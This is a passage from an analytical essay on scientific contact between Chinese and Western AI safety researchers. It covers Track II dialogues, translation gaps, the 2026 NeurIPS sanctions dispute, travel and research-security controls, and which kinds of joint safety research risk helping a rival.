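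The most useful idea for rivals is what Casper and Mindermann call an area of mutual interest, meaning research that a company or country can share without helping a competitor much. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete for orders but exchange safety information. Casper and Mindermann suggest that in AI this might cover methods of assessing risk, standards for managing it and some ways of verifying what a developer has done. They exclude sensitive intellectual property. American and Chinese nuclear scientists made a similar distinction when they agreed to work together on alarms and vaults but not on warheads.

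The Singapore meetings reach much further into industry than the International Dialogues. The 2026 contributors include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. Officials from Britain, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea took part, but the list includes nobody from the US government.

The two channels overlap, though, so they shouldn't be treated as independent evidence. All four conveners of the International Dialogues sit on the Singapore steering committee, as does Tse. Concordia AI helped to run the secretariat, and one of its staff was a lead writer. It also wrote a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Bridging organisations like this do a lot of the practical work in both places, and if a few of them lost their funding or their permission to operate,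 much of the contact might stop.

The Singapore participants agreed on more because they had fewer contentious questions to settle. Nobody has to stop building anything to support better research, and the Singapore Consensus leaves policy out of scope. It also acknowledges that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. In those cases developers lacked a reason to use the methods, which a research agenda can't give them.

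### Brookings, Tsinghua and the problem of words

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began a Track II dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, four years before Ditchley. The dialogue draws more on specialists in foreign policy and defence than on machine-learning researchers, but the networks overlap. Fu Ying, a former Chinese diplomat who has led the Tsinghua centre, signed the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai statements.

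The dialogue has produced a glossary that explains how each side understands AI terms. This work is modest but worth doing, because two delegations can sign the same sentence and mean different things by it, or argue about a policy on which they actually agree.

The English text of the London statement and its official Chinese translation define "non-state actors" differently. The English term covers individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental bodies that intend to misuse AI and are able to, while the Chinese term covers anyone acting without a government's authorisation. A private hacking company hired by a ministry to attack a foreign power grid would fit the English definition but not the Chinese one, because it has a government's authorisation. A government could therefore keep a promise to stop non-state actors, as the Chinese text defines them, and still hire such companies.

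The two versions also differ elsewhere. The English text puts "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These are probably translation errors, not hidden disagreements, but they would need to be corrected in a treaty.

Even "safety" is hard to translate, because Chinese generally uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from enemies). In the London statement, *anquan* appears in the phrases for safety research, national security, biosafety levels and biosecurity. An American who proposes cooperation on AI safety may be thinking of systems that malfunction, while a Chinese official may hear a proposal that also covers hacking, censorship and political stability. This may help explain why the Chinese benchmark grouped hazardous chemicals with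 gambling.

Some terms have become clearer. In 2023 the Ditchley signatories called AI safety a "global public good", an economist's term for something that benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. The Chinese version used only the phrase "common interest". A year later, in Venice, the Chinese text used the proper economic term.

### Experts whom governments appoint

Governments have also set up expert bodies of their own. The countries at the Bletchley summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, which reviews the evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

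Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). More than a hundred experts contributed and had full discretion over the content, so governments did not control the text. The United States backed the first edition but not the second. That doesn't weaken the report's evidence, but it makes the report less useful as common ground between Washington and Beijing.

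The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI with a wider membership. The General Assembly created the panel through resolution 79/325, and its 40 members serve as individuals. The same resolution set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for governments and other interested groups, as the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* records. The panel reported in July 2026.

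| Channel | Convener | Participants | How they settle the text | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues | Safe AI Forum, with local hosts | About 20 to 35 scientists and policy experts | They draft and sign it at the meeting | Five statements with policy demands |
| Singapore Consensus | Singapore's government, with non-profits | Over 100 people from universities, companies and governments | Rounds of comments on a draft | Research priorities, in two editions |
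| Brookings–Tsinghua | A think tank and a university centre | Foreign-policy and defence specialists | Each side explains its own understanding | A glossary of terms |
| International AI Safety Report | Governments from the Bletchley summit | Over 100 experts, advised by government nominees | The experts have the final say | A review of the evidence |
| UN scientific panel | UN General Assembly | 40 appointed experts | The members report as a panel | A report to governments |

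Scientists in the dialogues with the least official standing have made the boldest demands. The Beijing signatories, for instance, proposed audits that could shut a country's developers out of foreign markets. Governments have much more reason to pay attention to the safety report and the UN panel, but both were set up to assess evidence.

The UN process also gives some idea of how governments view the scientists' priorities. Before its Global Dialogue met, the UN spent six months consulting interested groups and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups ranked safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Only governments ranked capacity-building (help for countries that lack the skills and computers to use AI) first. The United States took part at working level, and its speaker, an adviser from the White House science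 office, emphasised spreading AI, economic growth and protecting liberty.

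## How much contact remains, and what is cutting it?

The dialogues involve a few dozen scientists at a time. Many more Chinese and Western researchers know each other through joint papers, conferences and jobs, or at least read each other's work. Few of them ever discuss safety policy, but norms can still spread through these ordinary ties, since a warning from a former co-author is harder to ignore than one from a stranger. By late 2026 both governments had made such ties harder to form, and a mistake by one conference had made things worse.

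### Joint papers

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looked at where the foreign co-authors of American AI safety researchers worked. China overtook Britain as the most common country in 2017 and still led in 2022, the last year with complete data. Nobody seems to have published a newer count of safety papers.

China's lead is less impressive than it sounds, because a large majority of the American researchers' papers had no foreign co-author. Bucknall and colleagues counted a paper once for every foreign country on it, so an article by authors in Boston, Beijing and London adds one to China's total and one to Britain's. They assigned authors to countries by the location of their organisation, not by nationality. A paper that two Chinese citizens write together at Stanford therefore counts as purely American,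 even if both of them talk to former classmates in Beijing every week.

In AI research as a whole, Chinese and American researchers work together more than researchers from any other two countries, but their collaboration seems to have peaked in 2019. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney found this by analysing 1.4 million publications from the past 25 years, according to The Wire China, a magazine about China's economy. Zhang sees the world's researchers separating into one cluster around China and another around the United States. China can still be the Americans' main foreign partner in safety research even as total collaboration shrinks.

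Besides politics, the growth of Chinese research could also be causing the decline. Suppose Chinese researchers write 1,000 papers in one year, 200 of them with Americans, and a few years later write 2,000, 300 of them with Americans. Joint work would have grown by half, but its share of Chinese papers would have dropped from 20 to 15 percent without anyone breaking off contact. Chinese output has in fact grown quickly, and Chinese scientists now have far more colleagues at home to write with. The Association for Computing Machinery, a New York-based society that publishes journals and conference papers, published about 40,000 articles in 2025. Of these, 40 percent had a corresponding author working in China, double the 2020 figure.

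Researchers also describe a reluctance that growth at home doesn't explain. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that, from personal observation, there had been "very few, if any, collaborations" between the two countries. Ren added that people worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. The co-authorship counts show that collaborations exist, or did until recently, but a researcher who is nervous about giving a talk is unlikely to start a joint project.

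### Where researchers trained in China work

There seems to be no current count of where AI researchers trained in China work. The figure Wasil and Durgin cited for the world's top researchers is from 2022, and the American visa system, the Chinese AI industry and pay in both countries have changed a lot since then.

The recent evidence is mostly anecdotal. A computer science professor at a leading American public university told The Wire China that it had become very hard to find any applicant from Tsinghua or Peking University. Visa trouble or better opportunities in China could explain this.

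Chinese companies also recruit in the United States. KrASIA, a business news site, reported that ByteDance was a top-tier sponsor of NeurIPS in 2025 and had a recruiting booth where staff spoke English and Chinese. The company has offices in San Jose and Seattle, so a Chinese graduate of an American university can work for a Chinese firm without leaving the United States.

American companies have long done the same in China. Bill Gates set up Microsoft Research Asia in 1998, and its first head was Kai-Fu Lee, who later founded 01.AI. In 2015 a team there led by Kaiming He introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train neural networks with many more layers and that researchers everywhere adopted. Bucknall and colleagues also point out that such American ventures helped the Chinese technology industry considerably. In the 1990s that was an ordinary side effect of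 doing business, but an American official today would probably see it as a drawback.

### Western warnings in Chinese

Researchers who can't travel can still read work from abroad. For AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, collected 61 mainland Chinese articles and online discussions about four Western essays. All four predict AI far more capable than people within a few years.

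| Essay | Authors | Main argument | Chinese items found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Leopold Aschenbrenner | The United States should keep its lead through a state project on the scale of the atomic bomb | 13 |
| Superintelligence Strategy | Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | States may deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 |
| AI 2027 | Daniel Kokotajlo and others | China and the United States race towards superintelligence | More than 20 |
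| The Adolescence of Technology | Dario Amodei | Powerful AI brings several grave risks, and people can defend against them | More than 20 |

Most of these items had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. Threads about Amodei's essay on Zhihu, a popular question-and-answer site, drew nearly 280,000. The fellow estimates that "AI 2027" and "The Adolescence of Technology" probably had more than a million readers and the other two essays hundreds of thousands. These estimates are rough because one person can view several summaries of the same essay, and not everyone who opens a page finishes reading it.

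The fellow describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic. One Zhihu user compared humanity to people in the back of a car discussing where to eat while the front is already over a cliff. But 85 percent of the items took no position on the essays. The coverage is evidence that Chinese readers have encountered the argument about losing control of AI, but not that they accept it.

Chinese editors also left things out. Only 43 percent of the items, and 18 percent of those on Amodei's essay, mentioned competition between China and the United States, which is central to all four essays. One translation replaced references to the Chinese Communist Party with "large state entities". A financial news site published nearly the whole essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the party as a threat. Since the originals appear to be freely accessible in China, the fellow thinks the editors were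 mostly censoring themselves rather than following orders.

The cuts may be why so much of the rest can circulate, but they also mislead. Readers of the shortened version learn that Amodei, the head of an American AI company, is afraid of what the technology could do, but not that he is among the most vocal supporters of keeping advanced American chips out of China. Anyone who finds this out later may wonder whether the warning was sincere.

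Still, this channel costs almost nothing and requires no travel permission. The fellow suggests that unofficial dialogues can now skip basic explanations of how AI might go wrong and start with practical proposals. That seems right for participants who follow technology news. Translated essays can spread causal beliefs, in Haas's sense, but their readers can't negotiate with the writers. The study also covers only Western writing that reached China, so it doesn't show how many Western researchers read Chinese work on safety.

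### Five days in March

Conferences let researchers meet people they have never worked with. About 25,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2025, according to KrASIA, and the organisers accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers. Tsinghua had more accepted authors than any other institution. China also overtook the United States in papers presented that year, according to one analysis that The Wire China cites. NeurIPS therefore had a lot to lose from its dispute with Chinese scientists in March 2026.

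The handbook NeurIPS released on 23 March for its next conference was the first to explicitly tie submissions to US sanctions, according to Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). The foundation behind the conference said it could not provide "services", including peer review and publication, to people representing sanctioned organisations. The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool, where researchers found dozens of Chinese organisations, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The rule also appeared to shut out Huawei, which had sponsored the conference in earlier years.

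On Wednesday the China Computer Federation, a professional society that also ranks conferences, objected and asked Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or do other academic work for it. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar appeal. Some Chinese scientists turned down invitations to help oversee the conference's peer review.

Researchers elsewhere were angry too. On Thursday Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore, publicly refused to review any papers for NeurIPS that year. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reported that Tan had no connection to a listed institution or a sanctioned country but thought the policy absurd and unfair.

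On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientists and engineers, joined the boycott. It accused NeurIPS of "injecting political hegemony into academic exchange", as quoted in The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). According to its *Statement* (2026), CAST stopped taking applications for money to attend NeurIPS 2026 and redirected the funds to Chinese conferences and to foreign ones that respect Chinese scholars' rights. It also stopped counting NeurIPS 2026 papers as major achievements when researchers apply for CAST projects, though it would still recognise a paper's academic influence if the relevant Chinese society had evaluated the paper fairly.

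NeurIPS reversed the policy later that day. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said its restrictions applied only to a much shorter list, as in earlier years. "The responsibility for that error is ours as an organization," it wrote in an apology quoted by Baptista of Reuters.

The timing suggests that CAST's announcement forced the reversal. But researchers in several countries had been protesting all week, and if the policy was a mistake, NeurIPS would presumably have corrected it anyway. The episode was one of the few times that researchers inside and outside China have pressured the same institution for the same purpose. They refused to review, much as the signatories of the KAIST boycott had refused to collaborate. However, they were seeking access to a conference, which benefited them directly, and a boycott over safety would require more sacrifice.

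### What the two sanctions lists forbid

The shorter list is the Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals, which the American government often uses against militants and drug traffickers. Americans may not do business with anyone on it, and business can include providing a service. An American foundation therefore had reason to ask whether peer review was a prohibited service.

The Treasury's search tool also covers other lists with much lighter penalties. One names companies that the American government links to China's military and surveillance industries. Americans may not invest in these companies' shares, but the list does not stop anyone from reviewing their engineers' papers. NeurIPS in effect applied the heaviest penalty to everyone who appeared in the search tool.

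The Commerce Department keeps another list, the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to the organisations on it. Reuters reported that hundreds of Chinese universities and companies are under American measures that stop them from legally acquiring a wide range of advanced technology. The mistake caused such alarm in China because researchers at any of these institutions could easily imagine that the conference would exclude them next.

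Sanctions law has caused trouble for scientific publishing before. The US Treasury once ruled that journals needed its permission to edit papers from countries under a trade embargo. It reversed the ruling in 2004, which let the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers go on reviewing and copyediting papers from Iran, Cuba and elsewhere. Yasser Roudi of King's College London said to The Transmitter that NeurIPS should have told researchers whether it had asked for an exemption. Others wanted the foundation to leave the United States.

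A later version of the NeurIPS handbook has only one line on which institutions are eligible, and it refers readers to State Department guidelines, although the SDN list belongs to the Treasury. This would do little to reassure a worried researcher in Shenzhen.

### Did Chinese researchers stay away?

CAST still had its measures in place in mid-April, three weeks after the apology, and there is no public sign that it has lifted them since. Its statement named only the 2026 conference, so the measures may lapse. If CAST issues a similar statement about 2027, the measures will look less like a protest over one mistake and more like a lasting policy.

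A scientist who had served as a NeurIPS area chair told The Wire China that many colleagues had decided not to submit, because officials might consider it "politically incorrect", which could damage their careers. National scientific bodies had also asked the organisers of Chinese AI conferences how to make those events more competitive. Lijun Wu, a Chinese member of the NeurIPS organising committee, wrote on social media that researchers could not keep depending on rules other people made.

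It is too early to know whether Chinese participation fell. NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December, and its satellite events in Atlanta and Paris begin three days later. The submission deadline was 6 May, according to NeurIPS, about six weeks after the dispute. A sizable boycott should therefore show up in a count of accepted papers by country, but no such count had appeared by 5 December. Attendance will be harder to interpret, because Chinese authors may also stay away for lack of money, a visa or permission to leave.

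Tie-Yan Liu, who heads the Zhongguancun Academy in Beijing, is due to give an invited lecture at the main venue of NeurIPS 2026 on 8 December. Liu will be the first invited speaker working at a university or research institute in mainland China, according to 网易's *NeurIPS 2026 首度跨三洲办会！刘铁岩成国内高校院所特邀演讲第一人* (2026). Liu previously spent more than twenty years in Microsoft's research laboratories. The invitation reflects what the organisers want, but it is weak evidence of how many other Chinese researchers will come.

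Chinese researchers were very prominent at two other large AI conferences in 2026. Their papers dominated the International Conference on Machine Learning in July, where Tsinghua and Peking universities led the world, according to the headline of 网易's *ICML 2026全景报告* (2026). Researchers had probably submitted those papers before the dispute, so this is not evidence about the boycott.

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, held in Bremen, Germany, in August, is more informative. *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a report by the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, gives the organisers' figures. China supplied more than 4,000 submissions, over 60 percent of the total, and 541 were accepted. It also had 669 registered participants, two more than Germany. But the reporter saw far fewer Chinese researchers in the halls than that number suggests. Bo An, a senior organiser, said this was because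 visa officers at the German consulate in Guangzhou had rejected many applicants.

The China Computer Federation had also lowered its grade for that conference from A to B. The grades affect promotions at Chinese universities, but the number of papers was still large, and 雷峰网 concludes that the grades matter less than people assume. That conclusion may not apply to NeurIPS, because a lower grade makes a paper less useful to a career, while a call for a boycott makes submitting look disloyal.

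### China's exit controls

China limits researchers' travel through published rules and, according to press reports, through instructions that officials give in private.

The published rules came from the State Council, China's cabinet, in July 2026 and took effect on 15 September. AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that officials can stop citizens who have broken the rules on importing and exporting technology from leaving the country if they may endanger China's "industrial or technological security". Officials can also bar citizens who do something illegal abroad from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. The State Council says the rules protect China's sovereignty, security and development interests.

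As written, these provisions penalise people who have broken a law and do not require AI researchers to ask permission before going to a conference. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, warned that officials can define security offences vaguely and adjust them easily, and that outsiders will understand the rules only once there are cases. Until then, a Chinese engineer can't be sure whether discussing an unpublished technique with colleagues abroad counts as exporting technology, so the safest course is to discuss only what is already public or to stay at home.

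The evidence for the requirement to ask permission comes from press reports. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), an article on a Taiwanese news site, summarises a Bloomberg report of 28 September based on unnamed sources. China has long restricted foreign travel by executives of state-owned companies, scientists in sensitive fields and some leading academics. Earlier in 2026 officials extended this to the private AI industry, and some top staff at companies including Alibaba and DeepSeek now need approval to go abroad. Officials have since told some founders and executives in AI and semiconductors that their spouses and children need approval too, even for short trips.

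Bloomberg's sources did not describe a complete ban, and it is unclear whether the rule covers the families of everyone whose travel is restricted. Beijing reportedly plans to add more people over time. The stated aim, again according to unnamed sources, is to keep technology, expertise and sensitive information from reaching the United States.

The case of Manus, an AI start-up founded in China, gives an idea of what worries Beijing. Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. In March Reuters mentioned reports that China had stopped two Manus executives from leaving the country while regulators reviewed the sale, and in April the government ordered the companies to undo it. The case showed Chinese officials how quickly a team and its knowledge could end up in American hands, though there is no evidence that it directly caused the new limits on families.

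Approval requirements needn't end safety meetings. Official control of the Soviet Pugwash delegates helped their reports reach the leadership, and a Chinese company researcher who travels with official approval might likewise be taken more seriously at home. But the requirement makes attendance harder to interpret, because a foreign organiser may not know whether an absent guest declined or was refused permission. People whose families also need permission to travel have another reason to be careful about what they say.

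Organisers could avoid the exit controls by meeting in China, as they did in Beijing and Shanghai, but Western guests then have to judge their own risk. AFP reports that Chinese authorities detained Min Zin, a political analyst and US citizen, in Yunnan in June. The American government says China is holding him improperly, while China says he is suspected of breaking its laws. The case has nothing to do with AI, but a university's lawyers may bring it up when a professor asks to go to Beijing.

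### The American side

The American government pursues much the same aim through research security rules, which are meant to stop sensitive knowledge from reaching a rival through research, hiring or travel. These rules mostly restrict who can enter the country and what universities and companies may do, rather than who can leave.

Under these rules, academics typically have to make several checks before a project begins, according to Bucknall and colleagues. They assess whether anyone could misuse the results and whether a foreign partner has links to the military. They may also have to look the partner up on sanctions lists and check the Commerce Department's list of controlled items, which includes some encryption software. Companies must report certain foreign investments to a committee that reviews them for security risks. The US government has also restricted private investment in Chinese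 AI start-ups and joint research with Chinese institutions, particularly on advanced AI, according to The Wire China.

Bucknall and colleagues complain that few of these checks take account of the particular technology. A professor who wants to work with a Chinese colleague on detecting faults in AI systems may have to fill in the same forms as one who wants to make the systems more powerful. The forms contain no instruction to favour safety research that an anxious administrator could rely on to approve it.

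Visa restrictions keep some Chinese scientists out of the United States. Those already there face more scrutiny than they used to, and Reuters reports that the authorities have investigated a growing number of them at American universities over alleged ties to organisations in China. Many still remember the China Initiative, which the first Trump administration launched against economic espionage but which ended up mainly targeting scholars of Chinese heritage. The Justice Department closed it in 2022.

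The American government restricts contact mainly to prevent theft and to stay ahead in AI. Its export controls on advanced chips are explicitly meant to protect an American advantage in AI. In the months before China's exit rules took effect, each country accused the other of stealing the capabilities of its AI models. Neither concern is unreasonable. The spying scandal that ended the laboratory exchange of the 1990s involved a real theft, though nobody has publicly traced the theft to the exchange.

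Researchers are often more cautious than the rules require. "Everyone tends to overreact in order to be on the safe side," the professor at the public university told The Wire China. His work is entirely public, yet he limits his dealings with Chinese colleagues for fear of attracting attention. If NeurIPS's explanation is true, it also went further than the law required, because a short list it had to check was replaced by a long one somewhere in the exchange between the foundation and its lawyers. Even if governments revised every rule on research security, contact lost to this kind of caution would not return quickly.

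### The most exposed ties, and the ones that survive

Face-to-face contact with people who work at AI companies is probably the most likely to be cut. Both governments want to protect what these people know, and China has reportedly begun controlling their travel individually. They would also have to carry out any norm about how to build and test advanced systems, since professors can recommend such a norm but can't delay a product.

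Joint papers should decline more slowly. Researchers often write them with people they met as students or junior colleagues, so today's co-authorship partly reflects the more open visa policies of ten or fifteen years ago. The damage from having fewer Chinese students in American laboratories now would mostly appear in the 2030s. By then, the senior scientists who convene today's dialogues may have retired, and fewer people with friends in both countries may be available to replace them.

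The dialogues seem more durable than the conferences because they are small and their organisers can choose a country that most of the guests can enter. Senior Chinese academics are also well known to their government, which has tolerated and sometimes helped these meetings. The Sino-American academy talks survived the break between the weapons laboratories in much the same way. But meeting in a third country solves only the American visa problem. Chinese participants may still need permission to leave, and after Bremen nobody can count on getting a visa from the third country either.

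Written work is the hardest form of contact to cut off. Researchers in China and the United States publish openly, and many Chinese companies release open-weight models. Delip Rao, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Wire China that ideas from DeepSeek and from Alibaba's Qwen models had already changed how the rest of the industry works. China could block the translated essays and the United States could discourage the use of Chinese models, but either would lose something useful by doing so.

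Reading and email work best between people who already trust each other, as in Sikkink's advocacy networks. Established researchers in Beijing and California can probably stay in touch this way for years, but a doctoral student starting in 2026 will find it harder to form the same friendships. All five International Dialogues so far took place before China's new exit rules came into force, so the next one outside China will be the first test of whether researchers at Chinese companies can still attend.

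## Can each side trust the other's researchers?

Even if every researcher could travel freely, Chinese and Western scientists would have reasons to be wary of one another. An American who hears a Chinese professor call for restraint may wonder whether the professor is repeating a government message. A Chinese engineer who hears the same call from an American may wonder who paid for the meeting and whether a slowdown would benefit the country that is ahead. Both may worry that a joint safety project would help the other side build a better model.

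### A safety institute without staff

China's formal channel to foreign AI safety bodies is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It debuted in February 2025, alongside the AI summit in Paris, as the counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had founded to study advanced models. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists eight members: Tsinghua and Peking universities, an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two bodies under the industry ministry. One of those two, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, evaluates AI systems. The other, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little connection to AI and does some work for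 the military industry.

The association consists of little more than its members. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, found no sign of a separate staff, research team or budget. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the association still had no staff or budget of its own in October 2025. Britain's institute, by contrast, started with £50 million a year and more than a hundred staff. The association's telephone number and address are at Tsinghua, and its website exists only in English. Singer and colleagues conclude that its main job is to represent China abroad, since it does not test models itself. The word order in its name also seems to depend on the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

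The association's leading figures already had reputations abroad. Andrew Yao co-convenes the International Dialogues. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, advises the State Council and chaired the committee that published ethical norms in 2021, which call for AI to stay under human control at all times. Zeng Yi has warned the UN Security Council about human extinction. Fu Ying, a former diplomat, has been the association's main public champion, although its website did not at first mention her. She wrote that it had government support, and an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, has confirmed this. It is unclear which part of the government the association answers to, but the state supervises all eight members.

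### Does closeness to the state help or hurt?

These ties make it harder for foreigners to know what a Chinese colleague really thinks. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expected participants from China to be closer to their government than Americans are to theirs. They thought this might limit what the Chinese participants could say and change how others interpreted it. This doubt also affects which joint projects Western researchers consider feasible, according to *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student's prize essay from China Focus.

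Fu's article about the association's launch shows the difficulty. Bengio has warned that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. Fu replied that open models may be easier to misuse, but their transparency helps people find problems. Many Western researchers would agree with her. But Chinese companies lead in open models, so a reader can't tell whether Fu was giving her own judgement or defending a national industry.

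The same ties give these experts influence. Academics in China often bring policy ideas to officials, as Singer and colleagues explain, and the cabinet listens to Xue. A foreigner would find a fully independent Chinese critic easier to believe, but that critic might have no access to officials in Beijing. The Soviet delegates to Pugwash were in much the same position as these experts.

The association's history also suggests that its leaders have aims of their own. After Britain and the United States founded their institutes in late 2023, some Chinese scientists wanted an equivalent, and several groups in Beijing and Shanghai appear to have competed for the role. Forming a network let the government include several institutions without choosing a winner. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly because it wanted to take part in international discussions, while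 the scientists were worried about catastrophe.

The best evidence of independence is probably what these researchers tell audiences at home. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024, Yao compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than humans. "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. His warning was much blunter than anything in the association's founding document, though it did not criticise any decision of the Chinese government.

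### Who pays on the Western side?

Western participants also depend on outside funding. According to China Focus, two private bodies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, have paid for the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua. For the International Dialogues, the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge recommended funding FAR.AI, which ran them at the time. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* acknowledges that the usual case for such grants is weak, and calls public discussions of the value of unofficial diplomacy "extremely fuzzy".

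A foundation can affect a dialogue without censoring anyone. If it gives money because it fears a catastrophe, it will tend to choose organisers who share that fear, and they will tend to invite guests who share it too. The funder's reputation also matters. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States partly because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans thought too friendly to communism.

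The people who study whether dialogues are safe also tend to run them. Two of the researchers behind Bucknall and colleagues' paper on cooperation between rivals work at the Safe AI Forum. Fynn Heide, who co-wrote the 2023 guidance on running dialogues, later became the forum's director. Their arguments may still be right, but these researchers have a professional interest in finding that rivals can talk safely.

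Western experts also move between organisations in ways that could look suspicious to Chinese officials. Jade Leung went from an Oxford research centre on AI governance to OpenAI, then became chief technology officer of the British government's institute. They might reasonably ask which of these employers had shaped her advice. But someone with her career can criticise her government in public at little risk, and a Chinese counterpart can't assume the same.

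Western researchers are free to speak, but that does not mean policymakers will hear them. The China Focus essay describes the Americans who attend unofficial dialogues and those who brief Congress on AI strategy as largely separate professional groups. Those who brief Congress mostly work for think tanks concerned with competition and security. A Chinese scientist who persuades an American professor may therefore have less influence on US policy than it seems.

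### How safety research can improve a rival's model

Some safety techniques also make AI systems more capable or more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. This helps stop the first model from giving harmful answers, but it also makes it better at doing what its users ask, including users in an army or an intelligence agency.

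Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, give another example from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Researchers who took it up for safety reasons seem to have contributed to techniques that let models handle longer texts.

A participant can also reveal how advanced a country's systems are without explaining how to build them. An engineer can do this just by saying which research areas their company is investing in. It is unclear how much harm this does. A government that learns it is behind may race harder, but one that has been overestimating its rival may relax. Guest and Williams found that formal models of such races reach different conclusions.

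Bucknall and colleagues looked for kinds of safety research that avoid these problems. They weighed four risks in four areas of technical work. Joint research could raise AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular catch up, expose secrets about other technologies, or give a dishonest partner a chance to do damage.

| Area | Example | Main dangers | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing a training run used | Inspectors see sensitive equipment; a partner hides a flaw in the tool | More suitable |
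| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A country pushes for standards that favour its own companies | More suitable |
| Infrastructure | Sharing a computing cluster for safety research | A partner tampers with it or uses it to build stronger models | Less suitable |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The rival learns testing tricks or secrets about defences, or gains access to the model | Less suitable |

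Verification is well suited to joint research because its purpose is to confirm a claim, not to discover something new. If China and the United States agreed to report every training run above a certain size, each would need a way to check the other's reports. A method that proves how much computing a run used does not have to reveal how the resulting model works, so developing the method together would not help either side build a better model.

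The two sides could also decide in advance what a check may reveal. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory and take pictures, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the host could inspect the aircraft first. Inspectors in a data centre might still learn about its security systems, and a partner could plant a flaw in the checking tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. These methods are still at an early stage, which is a reason to research them jointly, but no treaty could rely on them yet.

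A joint test of whether a model can attack a power grid would be much riskier. Testers look for ways to get the model's best performance, and these can be simple. Telling early language models to "think step by step" made them much better at many tasks. If one side shares a technique like that, the other can use it to improve its own models. Anyone trying to build a hacking system could also use a reliable score to track their progress. Designing a realistic test takes knowledge of how the grid is defended, which no government wants to give a rival. And if the two sides ran the test together, one might need privileged access to the other's model.

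Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out all joint evaluations. A test of whether a model makes biased or false statements would avoid most of these problems. Countries can also adopt each other's methods without working together. AI Frontiers reports that when the Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed several models in 2025, it used software the British institute had published.

Their ranking comes from reasoning about each kind of work, not from a record of joint projects, and it deliberately leaves out the benefits. Some historical evidence supports the idea behind it. The United States shared basic designs of its electronic locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, but later refused to give the locks to China. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the warheads.

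The subjects on which governments' interests match best may also be the most sensitive. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* (September 2026) reported a poll in which seven former American officials and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety rated twelve topics for official talks. The topics with the best combination of value and feasibility included models that could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and controls on models with biological abilities. Researchers could perhaps discuss the controls, such as who may use a model, without sharing the test questions.

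### Is safety talk a way to slow the other side down?

People in both the United States and China suspect that the other side's calls for a slowdown are meant to gain an advantage. They have some grounds, because a slowdown would not affect both countries equally. If every company stopped improving its models tomorrow, American companies would keep their lead, whereas years of negotiation would help China if its companies caught up in the meantime.

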